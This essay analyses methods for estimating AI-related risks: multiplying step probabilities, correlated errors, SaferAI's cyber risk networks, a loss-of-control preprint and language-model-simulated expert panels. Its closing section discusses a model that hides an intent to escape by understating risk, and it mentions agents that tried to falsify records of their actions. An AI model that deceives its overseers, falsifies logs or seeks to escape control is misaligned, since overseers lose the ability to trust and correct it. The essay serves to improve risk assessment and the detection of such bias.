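Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. For a theft of model weights, experts might first estimate the chance that a state's hackers enter a company's network. They would then estimate the chance that hackers already inside gain administrator privileges, and so on for reaching the weights, copying them and getting the copy out.

Small changes to every step have a large effect on the product.

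| Chance of success at each step | Five steps | Ten steps | Fourteen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 23% |

Raising all five estimates from 80% to 90% increases each by an eighth but increases their product by 80%. If the errors at the five steps were independent and typically about an eighth, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by about 30%. But an expert who overrates hackers at one step will probably overrate them at the others too, so the errors would cancel less.

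Analysts can also make an event look unlikely just by listing more steps. Suppose an attack has 14 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. The attack then succeeds 87% of the time, but an expert who gives each step 90%, out of reluctance to go higher, will estimate 23%.

### Missed routes and shared causes

A chain of steps describes one route to the outcome, and attackers may find another. If the listed route has a 1% chance of success and an independent route that nobody thought of has a 5% chance, the total chance of success is about 6%. Analysts can allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, an extra probability for everything they left out. In the methodology behind SaferAI's risk models, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

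People are bad at noticing what a diagram leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree gave that branch 8% of the failures. Others saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems", raising it to about 47%. They gave it only 14%, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

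Even when the list of steps is complete, multiplying their average probabilities can underestimate the risk if the steps share a cause. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time at the half of companies with weak security and 65% of the time at the half with strong security. Each step succeeds 80% of the time on average, and multiplying the five averages gives 33%. The true average is 44%, because weak security makes every step more likely to succeed, so the whole attack works 77% of the time at weak companies (0.95⁵) and 12% of the time at strong ones (0.65⁵).

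Experts can avoid this error by updating their estimate for each step on the success of the earlier ones. Hackers who have passed four steps are probably facing a weak company, so in this example their chance of passing the fifth is 90%, not 80%. This is hard in practice because the expert has to picture only the attackers who got that far.

### Whether splitting a question makes the answer better

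Experiments on decomposition have had mixed results. In 1993, Max Henrion and colleagues asked people to give probability distributions for quantities and found that decomposition did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested it in 1994 with 280 people and ten estimation problems. Splitting a problem into factors improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but otherwise it often made estimates worse.

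The number of attacks on AI companies is an extreme and uncertain quantity, so the first result is somewhat encouraging. But both studies used quantities with known true values, and neither involved a chain of steps against an opponent who can change plans.

Murray and colleagues give arguments for and against splitting a risk into steps. A narrow question is easier to answer, and it shows which step a defender should block. But someone estimating whether a state will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, including routes they couldn't list. Experts who estimate small parts may also have different attacks in mind, so the product of their answers isn't the probability of any real attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when there is good data on a whole step but not on its parts. Organisers could test whether splitting helps by using unpublished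 red-team results and having half the panel estimate the overall success rate while the other half estimates the steps.

### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI's cyber study, for which nine experts assessed one ransomware scenario, covers nine scenarios in all, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

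They calculate an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in its scenario succeeds. Some tactics can be carried out by more than one technique. If an attacker can try two independent techniques that each have a 30% chance of success, the tactic has a 51% chance (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3). If trying one technique rules out the other, the tactic's chance stays at 30%.

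These quantities form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. The network starts with an AI's score on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Experts estimate each factor for an attacker whose AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. When a new AI comes out, an analyst can enter its score and get a new risk estimate without convening another panel. Including the score also accounts for one cause that several steps share, since a more capable AI helps attackers at each of them.

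Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can trick people, so the estimates for phishing depend on how well the AI solves hacking tasks, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. To save time, they also left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. That is reasonable for one step, but in a scenario with five such steps, raising each from 85% to 100% would more than double the overall chance of success.

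Murray and colleagues combine the experts' estimates well, because each draw uses only one expert's answers. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 90% chance and another gives each step 70%. The first expert's answers imply a 59% chance for the attack, and the second's imply 17%. Half the draws would give 59% and half 17%, with an average of 38%, so the results would show that the experts disagree. Averaging their answers step by step would instead give 80% for each step and a single figure of 33% for the attack. If the computer picked an expert afresh for each step, only one draw in 16 would use the same expert throughout.

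Murray and colleagues also tested whether reviewers would catch errors in the starting values. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones. This is reassuring, but they tested only one reviewer, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

The formula would need to change before anyone used it for weight theft. Ransomware damage adds up with every successful attack, but a state that has stolen a model's weights gains little by stealing them again. The chance of at least one theft therefore matters more than the expected number of thefts. With 200 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success, the expected number is two and the chance of at least one is 87%.

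### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a very precise answer to a much larger question. It puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The researchers took their inputs from published work on AI risk. They listed six threats, such as deceptive AI and disabled off-switches, and gave each a starting probability. Each threat also has two or three barriers that might stop it, and each barrier has a probability of failing. Runaway self-improvement, for example, starts at 15%, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 45%. It therefore contributes

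0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 1.6%.

The six threats add up to 12.4% at the most likely values. To get the interval, the researchers gave each of the 23 inputs a range and ran 1,000 simulations, drawing each input independently.

The interval is so narrow because the 23 inputs are drawn independently. Some come out high while others come out low, so the total hardly moves. If the inputs rose and fell together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide. The right width is probably somewhere in between, because several inputs are clearly correlated. For instance, "scalable alignment techniques" is a barrier against three of the six threats, so if these techniques turn out worse than expected, all three threats become more dangerous.

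The researchers' own sensitivity test supports this. Moving only the six starting probabilities to the bottom of their ranges lowered the result to about 8.2%, and moving them to the top raised it to about 17.9%, both well outside the published interval. An analyst could narrow the interval further without learning anything, by splitting each threat into two smaller ones and drawing those independently as well.

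A second kind of dependence affects the 12.8% itself. An AI that can fool the people monitoring it may also be able to fake its way through safety training, so the barriers may fail together. In the extreme case, the weaker barriers against a threat fail whenever the strongest one does, so the threat gets through as often as the strongest barrier fails. The same failure rates would then give a 38% chance of losing control instead of 12%.

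The researchers state that they assumed independent barriers and that the narrow interval reflects the model's consistency. They also cite expert estimates for loss of control ranging from 10% to 80%, and note that they inferred several inputs that no source gives. The interval therefore mostly reflects how the calculation treats its inputs, and doesn't show that anyone knows the risk to within two percentage points. If the researchers had sampled one expert at a time, as SaferAI does, the result would have shown the experts' disagreement.

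### Reservations among risk modellers

Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, doubt that current methods can handle AI in general. Several of them work at SaferAI, so they want risk modelling to succeed. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can write a complete list for AI systems in advance, because these systems have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. The missing leak term, which would account for the unlisted causes, could therefore be the largest part of the risk.

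They also warn that Bayesian networks become hard to compute and to fill in as they grow. In a full network, an event that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. SaferAI avoids this by having each step depend only on the previous step and one benchmark, but that leaves out other links. For example, Murray and colleagues don't model how the number of attackers would probably rise if attacks became more likely to succeed.

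The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are. Two companies could therefore both comply while using very different models, even if one model treats all its inputs as independent.

### Simulated experts

Even SaferAI's simplified network needed 50 estimates from each expert for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas with different backgrounds in cyber security and had each persona work through a task's difficulty, give estimates and check them for overconfidence. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

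Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, the only one both had assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The formula multiplies three quantities, so these gaps compound. If all three were 55% lower, the total would be about one-eleventh as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

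The simulated experts' risk estimates were also inconsistent. They were sometimes lower for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions stated that it could also solve all the easier ones.

Their ranges caused a subtler problem. SaferAI calculates the average of an uncertain quantity from its lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

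Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100. The average is 24. A simulated expert who thinks AI will slightly increase the number might answer 11, with a range of 8 to 15. The average is then 11, so the calculated risk falls by half even though the expert expected it to rise.

Murray and colleagues think this partly explains one of their oddest results. The AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it for state espionage, the scenario closest to the theft of model weights. Another possible reason, given by the simulated experts, is that AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and this result supports that advice.

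### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated experts more thoroughly, in a Delphi study with language models in every role. Five personas gave estimates and reasons, another instance of the model summarised them without attribution, and the personas answered again.

In the first test, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's known success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the personas the other agents' results, and had them estimate the missing one. The benchmarks were Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (a set of 1,507 software vulnerabilities). For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

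Memorized results don't seem to explain this. When the models had to state Cybench results with no other information, their errors were roughly three to four times as large. When Lorenz and Fritz instead hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym became negative, so the models were evidently using what they knew about each agent.

The high correlations were easier to achieve than they look. On BountyBench, almost every agent does badly at finding flaws and much better at fixing them, and a forecaster who knew only this would get a correlation of 0.79. Within each type of task, the models' correlation was 0.71. Their largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents they had seen, and forecasters of future AI are in the same situation. The models' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true result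 only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

For the second test, Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, led by Murray, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware successfully with AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5 percentage points. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second by at least 11.6 points.

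They also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study. The models again came close to the human experts on probabilities but not always on quantities. These were the median answers for the most capable AI in the study.

| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
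| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The human experts' medians imply six times as many attacks as the baseline, and Claude's imply 79 times as many. The two models gave much the same reasons, such as law enforcement and limits on how many groups the market could support, so an organiser could not have used their explanations to decide which estimate to believe.

In the third study, on melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' estimate of 120 millimetres.

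The clearest advantage of language models is speed. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, while the human experts had needed weeks or months. Organisers can therefore find a badly worded question, reword it and ask it again. The ransomware worksheet put the average payment at $550,000 and the share of victims who pay at 30%. In each panel, four of the five personas multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, but the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. Once Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit, all the personas started close to $550,000.

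Simulated experts can conform to a group, as people do. One Claude persona had understood the same question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing that the panel's average was $254,000, it decided it was an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Nobody knows whether the human experts in these studies were right, so a language model that matches them may only be repeating their mistakes. In the laboratory trial with novices, for example, forecasters wrongly expected language models to more than double the success rate, and a simulated panel that matched them perfectly would have been just as wrong. Some agreement is also to be expected because language models learn from what people write, including the public reports that security experts read.

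Agreement within a simulated panel is even weaker evidence, because a persona seems to change the wording of an answer more than the estimate itself. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen one another's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only shrank to 4.4. Replacing the security specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by 2 to 3 points.

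Adding more personas hardly helps when their errors are correlated. If the errors of personas on one model have a correlation of 0.9, five personas are equivalent to 1.09 independent experts, and 500 are equivalent to 1.11. Using models from several companies is better, but these models are trained on much of the same text, so they may share errors too. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by the disagreement between models, because the final spread within a panel is too small.

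### Language models against superforecasters

Language models are now very good at ordinary forecasting questions. The best-known comparison with human forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which uses questions from prediction markets and questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and extrapolated that it would close in November 2026.

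It closed sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Superforecasters had expected this to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February, their median date for AI beating the benchmark was 2028. In November, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

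Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasises that superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of how they would have done on the questions that newer systems answer. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

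In Metaculus's live comparison from the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best AI programs was practically level with the team of ten professionals, trailing by 0.3 points per question, though Wilson reports that four of the professionals individually beat every program. A team of all 274 programs trailed by 12 points per question, so organisers who use language models still have to choose the good ones.

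*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for security. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. By August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. A system can therefore do well by copying the price and changing it very little. A company that wants to know whether a state will steal its weights usually has no market price to copy.

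When a risk is split into steps, every step after the first is conditional on the ones before it, and language models have been weaker at conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is working on a benchmark to measure this.

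### When a model forecasts AI

Language models have underestimated AI progress, a well-documented error among human superforecasters. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it went on to do. Simulated experts would probably also predict that an AI will reach a given hacking horizon later than it actually does.

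Using a language model to forecast AI misbehaviour raises a further doubt, because the model may be the kind of system the question is about. Suppose a developer asks its current model how likely its next one is to try to copy itself out of the data centre. Developers train their models to behave well and to describe themselves in certain ways, and this training could lower the current model's estimate without changing how the next model behaves.

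A model that intended to escape would also have a reason to call the risk low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model intends to escape, in which case it would always call the risk low, and that an honest model would do so 90% of the time. If the model calls the risk low, the chance that it intends to escape is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), or about 11%, so the answer provides no reassurance. An answer that the risk is high would be more informative, because only an honest model would give one in this example.

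This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that current models deliberately skew their forecasts. But the concern is plausible, since some of the agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI tried to falsify records of their actions. Employees who assess their own company's model also have a conflict of interest, but organisers can at least add outsiders to a human panel.

Organisers could check for such a bias by borrowing Lorenz and Fritz's method of hiding names. They would describe the same AI system to several language models, sometimes as the model's own successor, sometimes as a competitor's product and sometimes without a name. If a model gave a lower chance of misbehaviour when the system was described as its own successor, they could discard its estimate. They could also base seed questions on unpublished results of misbehaviour tests. Neither check would catch a model that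 understated the risk for every AI system but answered the seed questions honestly.
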